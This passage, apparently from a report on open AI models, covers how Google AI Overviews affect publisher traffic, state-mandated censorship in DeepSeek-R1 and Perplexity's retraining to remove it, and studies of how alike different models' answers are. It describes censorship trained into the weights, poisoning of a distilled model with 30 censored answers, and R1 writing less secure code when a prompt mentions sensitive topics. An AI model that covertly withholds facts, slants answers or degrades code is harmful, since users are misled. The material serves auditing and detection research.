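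These figures do not prove that Overviews cause the difference. Google tends to show Overviews for questions, and many questions have short answers, so they never led to many clicks. Chapekis and colleagues at Pew therefore reanalysed the data, allowing for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. The gap remained, but they make no causal claim. Rerunning the searches weeks later must also have put some pages in the wrong group, although that would more likely hide a difference than create one.

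Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, addressed the problem with an experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and had them keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. For some randomly chosen participants, the extension removed every Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Others saw Google as usual.

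Overviews came up on about 42% of searches. On those searches, participants who saw them made an average of 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by participants whose browser extension hid them. Searches without any click were a third more common among those who saw Overviews. The two groups clicked equally often on searches that triggered no Overview, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. Clicks on advertisements did not change. The participants were fairly heavy internet users on desktop computers, so the figure may differ on phones.

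A third group had every search redirected to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They visited other websites even less, but many dropped out or installed other extensions to avoid the redirection. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode the most, so the result is only suggestive.

A website loses a smaller share of its visits overall than it does from searches that show an Overview, because many of its visitors arrive from searches that don't show one. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Google had not yet made Overviews standard in the European countries where most readers of those editions live. After May 2024, English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or roughly 100 million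 visits a month. Xu and colleagues quote a fall of about 15% from the same study, but its October 2026 version gives the lower figures.

Even 5% probably understates the effect on people who saw Overviews, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. The data also stop in December 2024, and Google has since extended the feature to many more countries.

Unlike Wikipedia, most news sites lose advertising income when they lose visitors. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the pages that Overviews cited. They also mention a survey by Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, in which members reported a median fall of 10% in traffic from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. The music site Stereogum blames Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue. Publishers have an interest in blaming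 Google, and some of their readers may have moved to ChatGPT, so the experiment is better evidence than these reports. But if the losses continue, there will be less original reporting for any AI to summarise.

### Google's reply

Google says generative AI features make people more satisfied with Search and lead them to search more often. It also says it has added more links inside the answers, with website previews to encourage clicks. On traffic, it mainly argues that the remaining clicks are of higher quality, because people who click after reading an Overview are more interested in the page.

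Agarwal and Sen could check several of these claims in their experiment, and their write-up slightly revises the earlier figures, to 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more searches without a click. Participants with Overviews left the websites they visited just as quickly as the others, spent no longer on them and did not search more often. In a final survey, they rated the quality of results and the ease of finding information no higher. Links inside Overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks. None of the benefits Google describes appeared in the experiment, though two weeks is too short to rule out slow growth in searching, and Google can observe far more people than academics can.

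If people are equally satisfied without Overviews, as the survey suggests, then the feature has 2.5 billion users mostly because of where Google put it. That figure is poor evidence that people prefer Overviews.

### Which sources Google cites, and how accurately

Xu and colleagues found that citations in AI Overviews were less concentrated among a few sites than links on the first page of search results were. The five most-cited sites received 20% of the citations in Overviews, while the five most common sites supplied 47% of first-page links. Social media and similar sites made up 14% of citations and 50% of links.

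News organisations gain little from AI Overviews. In 2025 data from the Pew Research Center, news sites made up about 5% of sources in both Overviews and ordinary results, while government sites made up 6% of sources in Overviews and 2% in ordinary results. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most common sources in both.

On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all sites on the first page and about 0.75 for the first three links. Overviews therefore don't offer better sources to people who used to read only the top few results. The wider range of citations also has little effect on what people read, because so few click on them. Most people see only one text in Gemini's wording, however many outlets contributed to it.

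Xu and colleagues then split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each one with the cited pages. People rechecked a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with 98. The table gives the results.

| Relation of the claim to the cited pages | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported, at least in general terms | 89.0% |
| Not mentioned in any of them | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by one of them | 2.7% |
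| Supported by some and contradicted by others | 1.4% |

One Overview, for example, described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, although according to its own source the craft would only loop around it. About 58% of Overviews contained at least one claim that the cited pages did not clearly support. Support was above average in Overviews on politics and health, at about 94% and 95% of claims.

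The 11% of unsupported claims is probably too high as an error rate. The researchers did not collect social media posts, which may have supported some of the claims, and weather pages had changed by the time they checked them. If every unsupported claim in an Overview that cited social media were actually supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. On the other hand, a claim can match its source and still be false. The result is hard to compare with Forum AI's test of chatbots on the news, which measured truth rather than agreement with sources.

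Unlike the covert basic income chatbot, a slanted Overview would not have to wait for its subject to come up, because a person who searches for a policy has already raised it. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and support for policies. They did not test whether Google's Overviews lean politically, and their results give no sign that Google has slanted them the way xAI slanted Grok.

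### The publishers' bargaining problem

Until June 2026, a publisher could not keep its articles out of Overviews without hurting how they appeared in ordinary search results. It could add a "noindex" tag, which removes a page from Google's results, or a "nosnippet" tag, which removes the preview text under the link. Another control, Google-Extended, covered only the use of content in Gemini and other products outside search. Publishers that depended on Google for readers therefore had little choice but to let Overviews use their articles, even though Overviews reduced visits to their sites.

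In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose specific rules on it. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June 2026, requires Google to let publishers withhold whole sites, sections or single pages from its AI features, and bars it from demoting them in ordinary results for doing so. Publishers can also withhold content from training, including fine-tuning, though Google need not remove what its models have already learned. Google must tell publishers how users engage with their content in AI answers and take reasonable steps to credit them clearly.

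Google objected to the requirement for controls over single pages, arguing that it would have to crawl websites constantly. The CMA saw no evidence for that and kept the requirement. But it sided with Google against publishers who wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because it thought more options would make the system too complicated.

On the same day as the order, Google announced a switch that lets website owners opt out of AI Overviews and said it would extend the switch worldwide after tests in the UK. Sites are included in AI features by default, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*.

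Using the switch is still risky. If one newspaper withdraws its report of an election, Google can write the Overview from other newspapers' reports. The newspaper then loses its link in the Overview, which still appears above its link in the ordinary results. Agarwal and Sen similarly argue that a publisher is unlikely to get much traffic from a page with an Overview whether it opts out or not. Withdrawal would be a stronger threat if the publisher's material had no substitute or if many publishers acted together, but it would also make the answers worse for readers.

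Some publishers told the CMA that they would feel unable to opt out in practice, and asked it to move faster on fair terms, including payment. The CMA replied that the rule would improve their bargaining position, and said it would bring forward further measures if needed.

### The UK and EU cases in late 2026

Google has until March 2027, nine months after the June order, to comply in full. On 17 June the CMA added rules on fair ranking, which cover Overviews, and on letting users take their data elsewhere.

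A fourth rule, on defaults, was proposed by the CMA (2026) on 23 September. It would require Google to offer people in the UK a choice of search services when they first use an Android phone or the Chrome browser, and again every year. AI assistants could be among the options if they met technical and security requirements. The CMA expected to decide by the end of the year and was still analysing responses on 5 November (Wraight, 2026).

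The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 and is asking much the same question about the opt-out as British publishers did. In July it asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they would use Google's switch and why, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). The Commission also asked about Google's decision in May to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into one AI search. The click studies above predate that change, and the AI Mode results suggest that the change could reduce traffic further.

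The investigation was still open at the end of October, when five French publisher groups submitted evidence from the launch of Overviews in France on 22 July. A fine could reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). A French press association has separately asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for the content (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

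In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission found on 23 July that Google Search unlawfully ranks Google's own shopping, flight, train and hotel services above competitors'. AI Overviews are also a Google product displayed prominently on the page, but the Commission has not yet decided whether similar reasoning applies to them.

### What an open model would change

An open model could replace only the third of the five steps, writing the answer. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model that summarises web pages well, but they also need pages to summarise and people to read the result.

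The index is the harder of these to copy. Publishers let Google's crawler in because they need the readers Google sends, and a new service has few to offer. A newcomer can buy results from an existing search company, but then it depends on that company. Under the CMA's publisher rule, Google can no longer demand material for AI as a condition of appearing in search. The CMA hopes this will make access to content more equal, but it doesn't give other companies an index.

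Defaults are the other obstacle, because a person typing into Google's search box does not choose a model, whereas businesses that pay for each token can pick an open one because it is cheap. OpenAI attracted an enormous audience to ChatGPT without owning the browser or phone people used, but it did so with a closed model and a great deal of money. ChatGPT and Perplexity, the two newer services that the CMA names as search rivals, are commercial products whose owners control what users see.

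If the regulator adopts its choice screen, an assistant built on an open model could appear on it. That would remove one barrier, although people might still pick the name they know. The company running the assistant would still choose the assistant's sources, whatever model it used.

Open models have a better chance with small collections that someone already owns. A newspaper or a national library could use one to answer questions from its own archive, without an index of the whole web or Google's permission, and could decide how to cite its sources. It would still have to persuade people to visit its site, and most people now start their searches elsewhere.

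Users who only want the links back do not need another model. The extension in Agarwal and Sen's experiment removed Overviews from real searches, and participants were just as satisfied without them. But the extension worked only in Google's Chrome browser, and Google reviewed it before participants installed it from the Chrome Web Store.

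## DeepSeek-R1: censorship in downloadable weights and its removal

DeepSeek-R1 is a better test of LeCun's remedy than AI Overviews, because anybody can download the whole model, whereas no open model can replace Google's index or search page. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1's weights in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before it answers, and it came close to the best American models at a much lower price. As a result, Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in one day, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. But on many questions about Chinese politics, R1 refused to answer or repeated the government's position, even when it ran on computers with no connection to DeepSeek.

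### What China requires of AI companies

The Chinese government makes companies censor their own platforms and punishes those that fail. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that it has treated AI the same way since August 2023. Generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and avoid harming the nation's image, and providers must pass a security assessment before offering it to the public.

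The technical standards are more specific, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), published by the Slovak research institute CEIAS. A provider submits a test of 2,000 questions. The model must either refuse or answer within official limits on at least 90% of them, and it may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. A filter that blocked every mention of Tibet might break the 5% limit, which may be one reason companies train the model itself to give approved answers.

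### Filters in the app and training in the weights

The first layer of censorship is software DeepSeek runs around the model. The company's chatbot sometimes deletes an answer it has already shown, as Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes. Its API returns the error message "Content Exists Risk".

These filters can be crude, blocking questions that have nothing to do with politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about companies' annual reports. DeepSeek's API refused five purely financial questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Moonshot's own service for its Kimi K2.6 model refused 20 questions, six of them about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Kimi answered all 20 when accessed through another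 host. Anyone who downloads the weights, or rents the model from a different company, avoids these filters.

The second layer of censorship is in the weights, where companies create it by fine-tuning, which leaves no separate filter to delete. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied R1 outside DeepSeek's app. In about 97% of the censored answers they collected, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock reply favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it said that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. The remaining censored answers were refusals.

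A model can be censored on its company's website but have almost no censorship in its downloadable weights. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions in the same study when the researchers ran it themselves, but it was much stricter on Alibaba's website.

### How often R1 censors

Naseh and colleagues listed 96 sensitive subjects using an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions about these subjects from Twitter, Reddit and GPT-4o, then discarded any that at least one of three American models treated as unsafe, since a refusal common to all companies' models is ordinary caution. This step matters because OpenAI's o3-mini-high had refused about 83% of an earlier collection of questions on sensitive Chinese topics. From the remaining questions, the researchers kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

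R1's censorship rate on that collection is 100% by construction. A more meaningful rate comes from 30 new questions that another model wrote on each subject. R1 censored every question on 66 of the 96 subjects and more than 90% of the questions on another 20. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's disastrous economic campaign.

Other audits found much lower rates. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they failed to convey the key facts. The five models from outside China refused at most 2.8% of the time and gave completely inaccurate responses 6% to 10% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

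The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not just worse in general. The tested version of ChatGLM, which came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time. Pan and Xu think regulation may be an important cause but acknowledge that this kind of comparison cannot prove it.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from deleted articles. R1 returned an error or a blank reply on only 12 topics (1.9%). On 72 others (about 11%), its reasoning included some of the topic's keywords but its answer included none. Neither happened on any of 20 comparison topics.

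These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure censorship differently. If R1 names Taiwan and then recites the official position, Naseh and colleagues count the answer as censored, but it passes the keyword test that Qiu and colleagues used, and Pan and Xu would not count it as a refusal. Most of the censored answers in *R1dacted* took roughly this form, so an audit that counts only refusals will miss most of R1's censorship.

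The measured rate of censorship also depends on the questions asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covered a broad range of social issues between July and September 2025, and DeepSeek's models flagged only 2.5% of responses in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Chinese political topics were prominent among the flagged responses. Many people could probably use DeepSeek for months without noticing the censorship.

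### Differences between languages

R1 seems to censor its answers most heavily in Chinese. When Naseh and colleagues translated their questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The English rate isn't comparable, because the researchers chose questions that R1 had censored in English. SpeechMap.ai, a project that tests what chatbots will discuss, asked an updated version of R1 50 questions in English, Chinese and Finnish. The Chinese answers leaned furthest towards the state's position, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025).

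The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found the same pattern in another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

*Controlling information in the age of AI*, by contrast, describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. One possible reason is that a company's own filters apply to every language, whereas fine-tuning may concentrate on Chinese.

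Censorship by the developer cannot explain the whole difference. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, although their owners don't answer to Beijing. A more likely cause is that decades of censorship have shaped the Chinese text that every company's models learn from, in which case opening the weights would not help.

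### Whether smaller models inherit the censorship

DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It trained existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples to reason like R1. When Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to the six models, each censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. A model that learns from R1 does not automatically learn its censorship, which depends largely on which of R1's answers the developer uses.

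However, a few censored answers are enough to teach another model to censor. The researchers added 30 of R1's answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a small Qwen model on the result. The model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and became more likely to censor other Chinese subjects. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so a buyer who checked only those would not have noticed the censorship.

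In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built an automated search for topics that a model refuses to discuss. They still found signs of censorship training, including memorised official answers, in DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight Llama model, which had the lowest censorship rate in *R1dacted*. Naseh and colleagues counted how many questions the model censored, while Rager, Wendler and colleagues searched for any topic that might trigger a refusal. Censorship may therefore be present but rare in that model.

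### How Perplexity retrained R1

In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 intended to be free of Chinese censorship and named after the year of the US Declaration of Independence. Perplexity describes the work in *R1 1776*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, and The Decoder also describes it.

1. Perplexity identified about 300 topics that R1 censored.
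2. It built a program to detect censored questions in several languages, and used it to collect 40,000 user prompts.
3. It matched the prompts with factual answers and the reasoning behind them. The company called this one of the hardest parts, and it has not disclosed its exact sources.
4. It trained R1 further on this material.
5. It tested the result on more than 1,000 examples, with people and language models judging how likely it was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. It also ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, on which R1 1776 performed about as well as R1.

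An independent test supports the main claim. R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 questions when Naseh and colleagues tried it through Perplexity's API.

R1 1776's answers were not always accurate, though. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers to 600 of the questions with uncensored answers they had obtained from the original R1. One OpenAI model judged R1's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and another did so in 62.5%. R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin, for example, as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Perhaps the retraining taught it to answer confidently on subjects it knew little about. But the percentages are not error rates, because the judges only chose the better of two answers, and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's method with one of their own.

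The censorship can also return when a model is quantised, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Rager and colleagues found that a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 remained largely uncensored, but that a quantised copy of it again gave refusals in line with the Communist Party's position. Perplexity's page lists 12 quantised versions of the full model, which has 671 billion weights and is far too large for an ordinary computer. Those versions may behave better than the one tested, but a developer cannot assume that quantising a model preserves the correction.

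### Who decides what is unbiased

Perplexity chose the topics, answers and tests for R1 1776. It set out to remove one government's censorship, which is a narrower aim than removing bias.

Outside evaluators have political positions of their own. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English, and R1 scored zero in both languages. Ko, who sits in Taiwan's legislature, required a passing answer to acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, so an answer that only described the dispute could fail. Mistral Large 3, a French model under no obligation to Beijing, passed four questions in Chinese and three in English.

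The American government is not a neutral examiner either. Some in Washington want to restrict Chinese models, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". It reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The underlying rates sound less dramatic. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

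There is also no standard model to measure others against. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures. The descriptions were more or less favourable depending on the region the model came from and the language of the question. American models also differed significantly from one another.

Some corrections to R1 are matters of fact, not opinion. People can reasonably disagree about how an assistant should describe Taiwan's status, but Liu Xiaobo was not a Japanese scientist. Perplexity's work is easiest to defend where R1 withheld or distorted such facts. Anyone who dislikes Perplexity's other choices can, in principle, retrain R1 differently. But Naseh and colleagues consider retraining so large a model too expensive for academic budgets, so in practice other companies will make most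 of the corrections.

### Chinese models in 2026

Newer Chinese models behave similarly. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), DeepSeek refused 90% of English requests about China and 11% of those about other countries. Kimi K2.6 refused 85% and 11%, and Qwen3.8 Max refused 71% and 13%.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) included claims critical of China of the kind found in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% involving the critical ones. Claude Opus 5, by comparison, was more willing to help with the critical claims. Kimi K3's compliance was 64 percentage points lower for the critical claims than for the harmless ones, and Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 critical requests before the model could answer. Even if Kimi would have complied with every blocked request, the filter could account for only about 28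 of those points, so most of the drop probably came from the model.

The CEIAS audit tested whether the censorship affects answers about other countries, using 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, including Taiwan, on four Chinese models. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the Communist Party's leadership and China's peaceful development. The table shows how often answers on the ten most sensitive topics largely replaced discussion of the country in the question with material about China.

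| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The topic of the question triggered these answers, regardless of the country's relations with China. Questions about food or geography triggered them only when the question concerned Taiwan. All four companies work under the same rules, so the differences between their models suggest that the rules leave developers some freedom.

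This audit is weaker evidence about the weights than *R1dacted*. Claude scored the answers, and each model got each question only once per language. The questions also went through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts that may add their own instructions. The figures therefore show what an OpenRouter customer might receive, and the same models could answer differently on a private machine.

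### Inspecting the weights

When Grok's answers changed in April 2025, nobody outside xAI could determine why. Researchers who have a model's weights can investigate further. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes how to find the topics on which fine-tuning changed a model most. The researchers took the version of Qwen2.5 from before fine-tuning and trained it to match the fine-tuned model's internal activity on harmless text. They then looked for topics on which the two models still differed.

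Chinese political subjects ranked highest in Qwen but did not stand out when the researchers repeated the procedure on Meta's Llama 2, which is good evidence that the difference came from Qwen's own fine-tuning. An early DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights gave a similar but weaker result. The method cannot show what the developer intended, but auditors can use it to decide where to look. It needs the model's weights, so it doesn't work on closed models.

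### How many people use a corrected version

There is little public evidence on how many people use versions of R1 with the censorship removed. Perplexity's R1 1776 was downloaded 57,030 times from Hugging Face in one month, and its page there listed 11 models fine-tuned from it. Downloads are a poor measure of users, because one company can download a model once and serve thousands of people, while automated systems may download it repeatedly. R1 1776 is only one of 285 fine-tuned versions of R1 on the site. Downloads of DeepSeek's own models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. Most people who use DeepSeek's models probably use them as DeepSeek made them.

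Qiu and colleagues warn that products built on the weights may carry the censorship without their users knowing. A developer who fine-tunes R1 to answer medical questions, for example, has little reason to test it on politics. Yet *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, DeepSeek supported suppressing protests by affected parents and justified limits on press coverage.

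R1's censorship may also affect programmers. CEIAS cites research by the security firm CrowdStrike in which R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject, for example by saying the code was for use in Tibet. This is probably a side effect of training, since it would be strange for anyone to ask for it deliberately. It matters because American businesses that use open models mostly choose Chinese ones, and coding is the largest business use of AI.

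A developer could catch much of this before launch by repeating the published tests. The developer's customers are unlikely to think of running them unless they know which model the product uses.

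## The Artificial Hivemind study: whether many models produce varied content

LeCun's remedy works only if the assistants people build differ from one another. Perplexity deliberately made its version of R1 differ from DeepSeek's on Chinese politics. But most people ask chatbots for things like slogans, stories and advice, which governments have little reason to censor. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from different developers give varied answers to such requests, and found the answers strikingly alike. Other researchers disputed its evidence in 2026.

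### How researchers measure similarity

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. But differently worded answers can express the same idea, and hundreds of thousands of answers are too many for people to read and compare. Researchers therefore use an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

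The usual way to compare two lists of numbers is to treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them. This score, called cosine similarity, is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Calculating it means multiplying the matching numbers, adding the results and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

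A score of 0.8 is high or low only in comparison with the scores of other pairs of texts. It does not mean that two answers share 80% of their ideas. Much of the dispute over the Hivemind paper is about which pairs to compare it with.

### What Jiang and colleagues found

Jiang and colleagues started from 37,426 requests people had made to GPT-4 and identified 26,070 as open-ended, meaning that many different answers would be good. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 open and closed models and collected 50 answers per request from each model.

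They then averaged the similarity of each model's 50 answers to the same request. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both models wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

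The paper's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. They warned that combining several models may add little variety if the models had similar training.

### The critique

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also reanalysed answers from 43 open-weight models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them.

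Schaeffer and colleagues rejected the description of two clusters. In their own data, a two-dimensional chart kept only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers, so it could easily make the answers look simpler than they were. Three clustering programs that used far more of the information found between 4 and 44 clusters in the original paper's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model read each answer and label what it compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers from the 43 models, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The two-cluster description was wrong mainly because one idea was so dominant. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it was a favourable example for the original paper.

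Their more important objection is that Jiang and colleagues used too low a baseline: the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which averages about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program decided which ideas were different.

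Some of the effect remains under this stricter test. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so many people might well choose the same metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

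Without a human comparison, the 79% figure is poor evidence by itself. The 90.2% figure for rivers is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a similarity threshold, although it covers only one topic.

### The effective number of ideas

Counting different ideas can be misleading when one of them is far more common than the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues used a measure called the effective number, which weights each idea by how often it appears. If p is an idea's share of the answers, the formula is

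effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p),

where the sum runs over all the ideas. The quantity inside the brackets is the entropy of the shares, a measure of how unpredictable the next answer is. Three equally common ideas have an effective number of exactly 3. If one idea has a share of 0.8 and two others have 0.1 each, the entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639, and exp(0.639) is about 1.9. The answers contain three ideas but have slightly less variety than two equally common ones.

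The 15 models in the critique gave almost the same result. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. It was 6.23 across all 750 answers, but 132 of those listed several metaphors, which lets a model include rare ones without having to choose them over the others.

This measure helps explain why more assistants don't necessarily mean more variety. If a new model gives the same mix of answers as the existing ones, the effective number doesn't change, regardless of who owns the model or whether anyone can download it.

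### Comparison with people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues compared models with people in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (October 2026). They used 390 requests in 13 languages for which volunteers had already written about three answers each, and collected 50 answers per request from each of 23 open-weight models. They used the same embedding model as the two earlier studies, so the results are roughly comparable.

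| Pair of answers | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models answering different requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two people answering the same request | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Models giving different ideas for the same request | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two different models answering the same request | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| One model answering the same request twice | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

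The result partly supports LeCun. Using several models instead of one closed about half of the gap in variety between a single model and a group of people. But the models, all of which had downloadable weights, still gave answers more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers more alike than the human answers. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models that often wrote gibberish outside English.

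The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. When Davey and colleagues kept only the first 500 characters of every answer, the gap between a single model and people hardly changed, but they did not repeat this check for pairs of different models. The table also combines different requests and languages, so its small differences are weak evidence.

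Basque was the only language in which human answers were more alike than those of different models. Most models also handle Basque badly. In general, the better a model translated into a language, the less varied its answers in that language were. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a country that wants a better model in its own language to protect its culture may get less varied answers from it.

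A list of search results may offer more variety than any of these models. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a survey of how often models give the same one-word answers, cites a study in which all 27 models tested produced a narrower range of claims than a web search did. If so, an AI Overview placed above the links would narrow what people read even if Google never slanted it.

### Shared web data

Developers train their models on much the same public web text, so the models may already produce similar ideas before any company decides how its assistant should behave. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested this on pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3, before they were trained as assistants. Given only the start of a sentence about time, Llama compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." added in front, it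 compared time to a river 87% of the time. Olmo and Qwen mostly used a thief instead, but all three models favoured a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language.

Fortier and colleagues also tried to add new ideas by fine-tuning Llama on about 1,000 examples. Adding one example of the metaphor the model already used most for a topic raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river. The model adopted an implausible metaphor only after it was repeated five to seven times in the training data.

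This is good evidence that some convergence is present before fine-tuning, at least for metaphors on five topics. It does not prove that human writing is the source. The researchers did not examine the pretraining text, and their preliminary analysis suggested that the frequency of a phrase in that text does not predict which phrases a model produces most often. Recent web text also contains much text from earlier chatbots, so the pretrained models may already have learned how an assistant usually answers.

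### Preference training and distillation

Later training narrows the answers much further. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3 through its training, which they could do because its developers released a copy of the model from every stage. They compared three versions that share a pretrained base:

- Think learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.
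- Instruct started from a partly trained copy of Think and then learned from a broader set of answers, including many by OpenAI's GPT models.
- RL-Zero learned only by trying tasks and receiving rewards, with no example answers to copy.

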